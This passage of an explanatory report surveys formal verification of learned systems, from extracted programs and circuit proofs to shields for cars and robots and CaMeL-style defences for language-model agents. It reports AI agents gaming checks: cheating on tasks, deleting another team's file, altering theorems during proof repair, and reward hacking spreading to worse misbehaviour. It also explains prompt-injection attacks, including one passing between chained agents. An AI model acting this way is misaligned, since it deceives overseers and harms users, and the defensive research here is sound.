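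Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python programs instead. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memory states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. A program then worked out how each bit depended on the previous carry *c* and the next two digits *s* and *t*:

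digit = *c* xor *s* xor *t*, new carry = 1 if *c* + *s* + *t* > 1.

This is how people add on paper. The researchers used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than those in the tests.

The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and the method solved 32 of them. It failed, for example, when a network stored a continuous quantity instead of a few separate states. Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues present the method as a modest first step towards the provably safe systems that Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed.

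If the network is only a means of finding a program, a builder can skip it and learn the program directly from examples. Jiang, Hague and colleagues did this in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (February 2026), using C-RASP, a small language meant to capture what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program counts things as it reads a string. To check whether brackets match, for instance, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

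Their tool makes small random changes to a program and mostly keeps those that improve it. On the bracket task, this produced an incorrect program that was nevertheless right on 99.5 per cent of the test strings. The tool can also compare each candidate with a reference program and turn any difference it finds into a new example. With a five-minute limit, it found a program and proved it equivalent to the reference for 15 of 18 test languages. When the reference defined only which strings the program must reject, the tool succeeded for 11.

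This work did not use a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues explain that existing translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers. The results therefore show that such programs can be learned and checked, but not that anyone can extract them from a real model.

### Matching the network

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) proves both claims for networks with at most 12 hidden units. The networks answer questions about family trees and about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. One network decides whether a person has a father in the data. Its output always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if there is no father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if there is one. The network answers "yes" unless the output is negative, so these bounds prove that it computes the formula "some *y* is the father of *x*" for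 family trees of any size. A separate proof shows that the formula matches the specification.

Both proofs succeeded in 96 of 140 attempts. In another 12, the network made no mistakes in testing but the proof failed. Two of these 12 networks had an error that the tests had missed. They were supposed to recognise points with exactly one or two outgoing links, but they gave the wrong answer if every point in the graph was red.

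The specification matters as much here as it did for chips. In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe gave the checker only some of the properties that the right answer should have. After training with the checker's feedback, all ten networks passed the check on each of two tasks, but four were wrong on one task and eight on the other. In the main experiment, the checker had the complete correct formula, which an engineer could have run directly.

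For networks that classify pictures, nobody has such a formula, but researchers can still try to prove that a small part of the network, called a circuit, behaves like the whole. They usually find a circuit by removing components, replacing their outputs with constants, and checking on some sample inputs that the answer hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount. This is much like equivalence checking for chips. If the proof succeeds, the program leaves the component out and tries the next one.

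The table shows averages over 100 circuits for each set of pictures. A component is a single unit for the handwritten digits and a filter (a group of units that detects one pattern) for the other sets.

| Pictures | Components kept, using samples | Circuits that hold for all small changes | Components kept, using proofs | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
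| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits found from samples failed to match the network on some input close to the pictures used to find them, although they were only slightly smaller than the proved ones. But Hadad and colleagues used small networks, and each proof covers only small changes to particular pictures. The circuits are smaller than the network, but they still consist of trained weights and are not necessarily easier to read.

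### A closing quotation mark

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026), Somani tried to obtain readable and provable circuits in language models. This worked for two tasks in a tiny transformer with about 8,000 weights. One task was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and the other was to choose the right closing bracket. The quotation mark circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. The proofs covered all 128 inputs for each task.

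Somani then trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads (separate units that each carry out attention). He replaced softmax with a function that is easier to analyse, and after training he removed the steps that rescale the numbers between layers. He first looked for circuits in this model. The best small circuit for brackets was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and a later one was right on 255. A third was right on all 512 prompts it was tested on, but it included all 144 heads. A circuit for quotation marks with 17 connections was wrong on one of 512 prompts.

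So he built a circuit that he could verify. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that select which earlier token to read, then retrained only the parts that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model. In the final circuit, an early layer processes the tokens, one of the two programs finds the opening quotation mark, and the mark's type determines the output.

A solver checked four properties of this circuit in 67 seconds:

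- It chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.
- Irrelevant changes to the text do not affect its choice.
- Each of its three connections is necessary for some prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if every number just before the output changes by up to 0.01.

Somani states that his proofs concern the model he built rather than the one he trained, and that at this scale they cover only quotation marks. The proofs compare only two possible next tokens and apply only to the listed prompts, and he reports an input outside the list for which the circuit is wrong. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have established the first property, so the solver was mainly useful for proving the last one, which covers infinitely many changes.

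The full model also has another way of doing the task. When Somani switched off both of the heads he later replaced, the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof about the circuit therefore describes one mechanism that works, but the full model may also use others.

### Transformers as automata

Another approach is to translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, since computer scientists already have methods for checking equivalence and other properties of these automata. The automaton stores a list of *r* numbers. For each token, it multiplies the list by that token's fixed matrix, and a final step turns the list into an output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a translation for a transformer with a single attention layer.

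They first rewrite attention as a running average. If *A* is the weighted average of the values so far and *W* their total weight, then a new value *v* with weight *w* changes the average to

*A*′ = (*WA* + *wv*) / (*W* + *w*).

A recurrent network can do this one token at a time. (The published construction divides by the total weight once too often, which is easy to correct.)

The next step uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output for the combined text. If an automaton with *r* numbers can reproduce the model, those numbers can hold everything about a beginning that affects the output, and the table has a simple structure that algebra can detect. The smallest such *r* is called the rank of the table, so a low rank means that a small automaton can reproduce the model.

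The table is far too large to build for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to three tokens, it would have more than 10<sup>28</sup> cells. Agarwal and colleagues call the table's size a fundamental bottleneck and have not tried the method on a real transformer. They also propose testing whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same probabilities as a known automaton. This test uses only samples of the model's text, but its result is statistical, and the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with the length of the text.

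### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A proof can guarantee that a network reaches a minimum accuracy without showing that it matches a program exactly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees of this kind, using knowledge of how a network works to shorten the proof. The paper studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers much more attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the weighted average, and the network copies it to the output.

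The model has 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can still try them all. Because attention produces an average, one shorter proof checks only certain simple cases, with at most three different numbers. If the right answer scores highest in those cases, it also scores highest in mixtures of them. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simple pattern "larger numbers get more attention" and allow for the error this causes.

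| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple cases | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.31% |
| Also use the simple pattern | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

Checking only the simple cases takes about four million times less work than trying every input and lowers the accuracy that can be proved by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in all three rows.

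Much of the loss arises because the proof, like interval bounds, assumes the worst for each part separately. Without one mathematical trick that reduces this problem, the last figure falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent. The simple pattern is very accurate, about 620 times as strong as the next largest component, but it results from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small leftovers combined in the worst possible way, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They call these leftovers structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do not add up.

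*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing explanations of networks, since a faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. That may be their best use for now, because the networks in these proofs have only one layer, and errors would have many more chances to add up in a deep network.

### Skills without a short program

Nearly all these successes involve tasks that people can describe in a few lines. Many other skills may have no such description. If a network has memorised the phone numbers of a million people, each with seven random digits, any program that gives the same answers must contain about 23 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes, because the digits have no pattern. Much of what a language model has learned could be similar, such as which verbs are irregular, which words sound rude in which company, and what people in different towns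 call a bread roll. An extracted program that reproduced millions of these associations might be as large and unreadable as the network.

Size alone wouldn't prevent a proof. A computer can easily check that every entry in a phone book has seven digits, though proving that the numbers are right would require a second phone book. Intel ran equivalence checks on millions of lines of RTL, but its engineers had organised their designs into parts and had another description to compare them with. A program made of millions of unexplained rules would have neither advantage.

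Somani's bracket-matching results show a different problem. The tiny transformer did this simple task with six connections, but the larger model apparently spread the same skill over all its heads. That matters a great deal for proving something about the network itself, though not for replacing it, because a short program for matching brackets already exists.

Optimists can reply that networks look more complicated than they are. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and training picks one more or less at random. Michaud and colleagues remove some of this randomness before extracting a program. Their program for adding the last five numbers contained puzzling constants such as 198 and 483 without this step, but when they included it, the program stored five numbers and added them. Hara and Watanabe extracted a 355,428-character formula for whether a point is next to a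 red one, and it simplified to a short rule.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) provides some evidence from larger models too. It used a language model to write Python programs that predict which tokens each attention head attends to. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match, the best programs averaged 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for a model with 1.1 billion weights and 79 per cent for one with about 3 billion. The higher scores for larger models could mean that their heads have narrower functions that are easier to describe.

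But these programs are approximations without proofs, and they replace only the step that selects which parts of the text to use, not the processing of those parts. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 16 per cent. In the 1.1-billion-weight model, deleting the same heads did about as little damage as replacing them, until roughly a quarter were gone. So some of the best-fitting programs may describe heads that do little.

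Jiang and colleagues cite a conjecture, which would also help the optimists, that C-RASP can express every string-recognition task that transformers can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones. Even if this is true, the programs may be long. C-RASP can express any finite list of strings by spelling out every string, but the program then grows with the list.

A builder could also separate facts from procedures. For example, a program could look up a drug in a table and recommend a dose no higher than the listed maximum. A builder could prove that the program always respects that limit, whatever the table contains, so a larger table would not make the proof harder, though its entries could still be wrong. This works only if the skill divides neatly into a table and a short procedure, and it is unclear how much of language can be divided this way.

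Researchers could settle much of this by extracting programs for the same skills from a series of increasingly large models and requiring the programs to match the models exactly on new inputs. If the programs stay short as the models grow, the optimists are right about those skills. If the programs grow with the number of weights, or stay short only when researchers tolerate errors, extraction will probably remain limited to simple tasks. The test would have to include skills that nobody can yet write as a program, because success with brackets and quotation marks can't show whether extraction works for the rest of language.

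## Can a verified component contain an unverified learned one?

A small verified component can limit what a large neural network does, whatever the network's weights. The engineer leaves the network unrestricted and adds a shield, an ordinary program or circuit that replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. This works well when safety depends on a few measurements, such as a robot's distance from a wall. It works only partly for language-model agents. Several designs now block nearly all of one kind of attack, but the agents complete fewer tasks.

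### A car that can always stop

Suppose a network drives a car towards a wall and chooses the car's acceleration ten times a second. The car must never hit the wall. A shield has to check whether the car can still stop in time, because a shield that only checked whether the car was touching the wall would act too late.

A car that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a rate *b* stops within *v*²/(2*b*). At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 m. If the wall is a distance *d* away, the car can stop in time as long as

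*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

Suppose the wall is 11 m away and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². In the next 0.1 seconds the car would travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, which raises its stopping distance to 10.40 m. It would need 11.41 m in total, so the shield blocks the action and brakes. If the network proposed a steady speed instead, the car would travel 1 m and have exactly the 10 m it needs to stop, so the shield would allow it.

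The condition is an invariant. The shield accepts an action only if the condition will still hold afterwards. The condition also holds if the shield brakes, because braking shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid when developers enlarge or retrain the network.

The proof's guarantee applies to the car only if the sensors are accurate, the brakes respond at once and *b* really is 5 m/s². If ice cuts braking to 2 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 25 m. A shield that still used the old figure would let the car come as close as 10 m to the wall at that speed before braking, and the car would hit the wall at about 7.7 m/s.

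The engineer could set *b* to 2 m/s² permanently. The shield would then limit the car to 6.6 m/s at 11 m from the wall, even on a dry road where 10.5 m/s would be safe. Alternatively, the car could measure how slippery the road is, but then that measurement becomes part of the trusted base.

### Fallback controllers and barrier functions

A car's fallback can be to stop, but an aircraft in flight needs one that keeps it flying. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for such cases. It combines an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved can keep the aircraft stable from any state within a certain region. A small program monitors the aircraft's state and switches to the simple controller before the aircraft can leave that region. If the switch comes too late, the proof no longer applies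 and the simple controller may be unable to recover.

A sudden handover can be rough. Control barrier functions tighten the limits gradually instead. For the car, let *h* be the distance it has to spare:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The shield requires the rate at which *h* changes to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The less distance the car has to spare, the more slowly it may use it up, so *h* can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. For the car's acceleration *a*, this works out as

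*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

With *α* = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate when it is 20 m from the wall. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 m, and at 4.5 m/s² or more at 11 m. With *α* = 10, it may keep a steady speed until it is 11 m away, but then it must brake hard almost at once. A smaller *α* therefore gives a smoother ride but restricts the car earlier.

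If the network's output is below the limit, the shield passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it uses the limit. This is the clamp from the valve example with a limit that moves. The limit never falls below −*b*, so the brakes can always deliver it. A suitable *h* is easy to find for a car and a wall, but finding one for a walking robot or a crowded road can be a research problem, much like finding invariants for control logic.

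### Checkers inside processors

Chip researchers have also used small checkers to limit the effects of circuits they could not fully verify. In *SPECS*, Hicks, Sturton and colleagues (2015) reviewed 301 published faults in AMD processors made between 2006 and 2013. They judged 28 critical for security, because an ordinary program could use them to affect parts of the processor reserved for the operating system. Nearly two-thirds of these involved a wrong change to a protected register.

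SPECS adds circuits that check such changes while the processor runs. One invariant is that the processor may switch from low to high privilege only because of a reset or an exception (an event that passes control to the operating system). If a change would break an invariant, the circuit blocks it and raises an exception so existing recovery software can take over. Hicks and colleagues built SPECS into an open-source processor and tested it on 14 faults modelled on real ones. It caught 86 per cent of them, added less than 5 per cent to the chip's area and power, and did not slow software.

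SPECS adds little hardware because it checks so little. It would not detect a wrong division, for example. An earlier design, Diva, checks everything by adding a second processor core, slower but formally verified, that repeats the fast core's calculations. Hicks and colleagues reject this approach because it takes so much extra hardware. Their own circuits rely on the instruction set's specification and the memory system being correct, although Arm's and Intel's bug counts suggest that many faults are in the memory system.

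### Robots with a small verified network

The car's shield has to check every action. Engineers can reduce this work by verifying part of the learned system in advance. Corsi, Kim and Fox do this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) with a design called FEARL, which splits a robot's network in two. A large controller condenses camera pictures and an instruction, such as which coloured area to drive to, into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action, using this list and readings from safety sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions.

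The specification covers only the small network, so the large controller remains unverified. It forbids the small network from choosing certain actions when the sensor readings are in certain ranges, whatever list of numbers the network receives. If the controller misreads a picture, the robot may go to the wrong place, but the error can't make the small network choose a forbidden action.

Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe to find regions of the small network's inputs where it obeys these rules. The result is weaker than an ordinary proof because ε-ProVe relies on random samples. They set it so that, with 99.99 per cent confidence, the network would break the rules in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. In the certified regions, the robot carries out the network's action directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

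The table shows the results in simulation. With the shield, there were no safety violations in any of the tests.

| Task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional game | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
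| Indoor robot, ready-made controller | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and is needed only once for each trained network. The shield had little effect on success in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the robot with the ready-made controller, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. Corsi and colleagues point out that a replacement action is safe but not necessarily good for the task, and a few unhelpful ones at important moments could make a robot fail.

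They also tried a version of the indoor design on a real robot. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1 per cent of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. However, 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

The share of inputs certified says little about how safe the robot is in use, because a robot does not visit all inputs equally often. The theorem that Corsi and colleagues prove limits the violation rate to

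*ρDV*,

where *ρ* is the share of the certified volume that may be wrong, *V* is the share of inputs certified, and *D* is how much more often the robot meets its most common inputs than it would if it met all inputs equally often. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, *ρ* is 0.005 and *V* is 0.789. If *D* is 100, the theorem allows violations 39 per cent of the time. *D* could easily be higher, since the small network has 23 inputs in this case and a robot driving around a room produces only a tiny fraction of their possible combinations. The robots did far better than this limit, but the evidence for that comes from the tests.

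The rules also cover only what the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. A distance sensor can't distinguish a glass from a book, so the engineer would have to trust the large network, which nobody can verify, to recognise the glass.

### Agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent that handles email has no distance sensor, and its mistakes are harder to define. But one type of failure, prompt injection, can be described fairly precisely. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text obeys them. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

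In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suggested dividing the work between two language models. Researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him about a meeting. The first model sees the request but not the chat, and writes a short program:

1. Fetch the messages.
2. Have the second model extract Bob's address.
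3. Send him the text about the meeting.

The second model reads the messages but has no tools, so it can only return an answer. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. If a message contains an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because no step in the plan deletes files. Security researchers use the term control-flow integrity for this property, that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan.

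A message could still supply the wrong address for Bob. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid payments to a recipient whose details came from untrusted text. The interpreter acts as the shield, while both language models remain unverified.

Microsoft's Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but lets the main model plan one step at a time. It hides untrusted content from that model by storing the content in variables. If the main model needs information from a variable, a second model without tools can extract an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the format, which limits how much information an attacker's text can pass to the main model.

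Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack. Without policies, some attacks succeeded against each design they tested, including Fides. With policies on, Fides completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model, because the policies stop a basic agent from taking important actions once it has read untrusted text.

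### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks policies one tool call at a time, so it may stop a task halfway through, after the agent has made changes. For the same reason, it has no natural way to express that something must happen later, such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must close it before finishing".

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent acts. The system turns the first model's program into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the program. A model checker, the kind of tool Intel used on the Pentium 4's control logic, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might allow an agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a security team has approved it. If any path leads to the disconnection without an approval, the model checker returns that path, and the language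 model can use it to correct the plan.

The state machine assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans but won't miss a violation because of a loop. Rules that depend on particular values, such as who may read a document, can still only be checked when the program runs. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to translate a user's request into formal rules, which saves work but makes the translation part of the trusted base.

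### Several agents

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, and a guarantee that holds for each agent does not automatically hold for the group. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent's program put text from a database into a request to another agent. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted because the first agent was its user, so it carried out an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database.

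Every agent had followed its own rules, as the Core i7's execution cluster had when a faulty protocol caused wrong error reports. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the model that plans the next agent's work never receives the data.

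The tests covered 97 ordinary tasks and, for each model, 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The policies on data were switched off, so the results show the drawbacks of separating instructions from data without any further rules.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
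| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

On average across the five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The older models became nearly useless, while the two strongest kept most of their ability. Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it could not react to surprises. Stronger models are better at anticipating surprises, so the loss of ability will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

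GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so in this test multi-CaMeL lowered its performance by about 21 percentage points without preventing any additional attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every leading model they tried. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

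### Proving the interpreter correct

All these designs depend on the interpreter tracking labels correctly, and CaMeL came without a proof that its interpreter does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that the interpreter misses some indirect influences, so a value that depends on a secret can keep a public label. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every operation passes labels on, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that secrets can't leak.

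The theorem guarantees a secrecy property similar to the one Spectre violated. If two runs differ only in their secrets, an outsider must have the same probability of observing any given result in both. The property is stated in probabilities because language models' outputs are partly random. It doesn't cover leaks that depend on whether the program finishes. The theorem applies to every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running.

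Strict tracking would make some ordinary requests impossible, such as paying a bill described in a file. The language therefore has a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. The agent's model must decide where to use this command while writing the program, before it sees any outside data. A second theorem guarantees that the command can't cause a secret to leak, even if the model uses it carelessly.

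Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them. Across three language models, only two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had changed. The agent did what the user asked, and a label that records where data came from can't show whether a bill is genuine.

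The comparison with CaMeL is not quite even, because the new agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and has a command that marks data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed that command for two of the models, the agent completed five or six fewer runs out of 48, and every attack failed. The attack figures are also less impressive than they look, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would include. Separating the two models was generally enough to stop those attacks.

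### Agents that click

Policies are easier to write for tools with a clear meaning, such as "send money", than for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A click at a certain position might close a window or delete a file, and the interpreter can't determine which. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a complete plan for each task without seeing the screen. Each plan included branches for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo.

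The protected agent completed up to 57 per cent of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, counting a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, it completed 28 per cent. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on Fides, which consults the planning model again after every step, used 29.6 times as many.

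An attacker still can't add steps to the plan. But someone who controls part of the screen, such as an advertisement, may be able to mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the program takes the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing several sources of information about the screen, but found these checks unreliable. The checks that worked better also blocked more legitimate actions. The guarantee therefore limits which actions the agent can take, but doesn't ensure that it takes the right one.

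For an agent, the fallback is usually to do nothing, which is not always safe. If an agent has cancelled a flight and the interpreter then blocks the new booking, the user has no flight. An engineer would have to identify such pairs of actions in advance and require the agent to complete both or neither, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Training against the checker

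Training can steer a learned system towards the gaps in its checker, whereas nothing steers the faults in a chip that way. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and behaviour that the checker wrongly accepts may earn one. Suppose a shield wrongly accepts one in a million of the actions a robot might take. If the robot chose at random ten times a second, it would take a wrongly accepted one about once every 28 hours. If those actions also helped it finish faster, training could make them common.

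Chip designers optimise against their checks too. They remove spare time from a circuit until it barely passes timing analysis, which is harmless as long as the check covers everything that matters. A network that learns to drive as fast as the car's shield allows will likewise stay safe on a dry road. But it will often be at the shield's limit, where its safety depends completely on the braking figure being right. On ice that figure is wrong, and the network could hit a wall when a cautious driver, still 30 m away, could stop.

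AI agents exploit gaps in the checks on their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate in December 2026 ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

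The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even a rate of 0.8 per cent means about 80 cases in 10,000 runs, and that rate was measured in particular scenarios and isn't guaranteed to hold in others.

Training can cause part of the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards models for reaching a desired result, and a model may learn to earn the reward by cheating. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

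Neither study tested a formally verified shield. If a check is sound and its specification is complete, no amount of training can get an unsafe action past it. The same is true of a proof checker that judges an AI system's output. But training can still favor actions that exploit errors in what the proof assumes, including the specification, the sensors and any world model. A language model that plans an agent's work could also learn to mark data as trusted more often than it should, if that helps it complete tasks.

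Corsi and colleagues certified their robots' networks and added the shields after training, so the networks could not adapt to the shields. Their results may not hold if a robot keeps learning with its shield on. Developers could avoid this problem by training without the shield, but then the network would not learn to work within the shield's limits, and the shield would probably intervene more often.

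## Do proofs written by AI change the cost?

Proofs take much less work to write with AI. In 2026, AI agents proved a small operating-system kernel correct in 102 days, and re-proved thousands of difficult theorems about software without an expert's help. Agents are much worse at deciding what to prove. When an agent writes its own specification, it often leaves out part of what the user wanted, and the proof may still succeed.

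### The old price

A verified program used to need far more lines of proof than of code. Donaldson (2026) gives figures for two projects. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C when its developers first verified it, and the proof that the C matches the specification took about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of code. CompCert, a C compiler proved to produce output that behaves like the source code, has about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines that define the languages involved and 32,000 lines of proof. One study of seL4 and other large proofs suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

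The proofs also had to change with the code. When seL4's developers added one feature, called reply capabilities, re-verifying the kernel took them about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979. They thought a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if it then stayed the same, but real programs keep changing. Hardware proofs were just as fragile. Bourgeat gives the example of a harmless change to a queue that would take days to re-verify.

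### Why nobody has to trust the AI

Proofs are easier to check than to find. An AI agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program checks every step. Suppose the agent has to show that if *P* and *Q* are both true, then so are *Q* and *P*. If it uses *P* where the proof needs *Q*, the checker stops at that line and reports what is still missing, and the agent tries again. A made-up step wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker works.

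The agent must not be able to change the theorem, though. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had language models repair broken proofs in 180 runs. The proof checker Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of those the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. This never happened when the model could edit only the body of the proof. That restriction had little effect on success. It led to 29 valid repairs out of 36, compared with 31 when the model could edit the whole file.

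Long proofs are only one of four obstacles that Donaldson describes. Two others are that verification tools often can't handle the messy features of real code and that few teams have enough experts. Donaldson expects AI to help with both, and used it to complete a sizeable proof in Lean with no previous experience of the language. AI has also helped build a verification tool, Vibecheck, which was the runner-up in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

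The fourth obstacle is that automatic verification algorithms run out of time or memory. Donaldson is less sure that AI changes this, because a clever language model can't reduce the number of states a system has. AI could still do some of the work of maintaining proofs. Amazon's engineers have found that small, seemingly unrelated edits can stop a solver from verifying code it previously verified. An agent could adjust the annotations until the proof works again.

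Building tools faster also means users have to trust more of them. A proof in Lean can be checked separately, but when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, users have to trust Vibecheck. Donaldson and colleagues found several bugs even in major commercial equivalence checkers for hardware, including some that made a checker "prove" something false.

### What agents have proved

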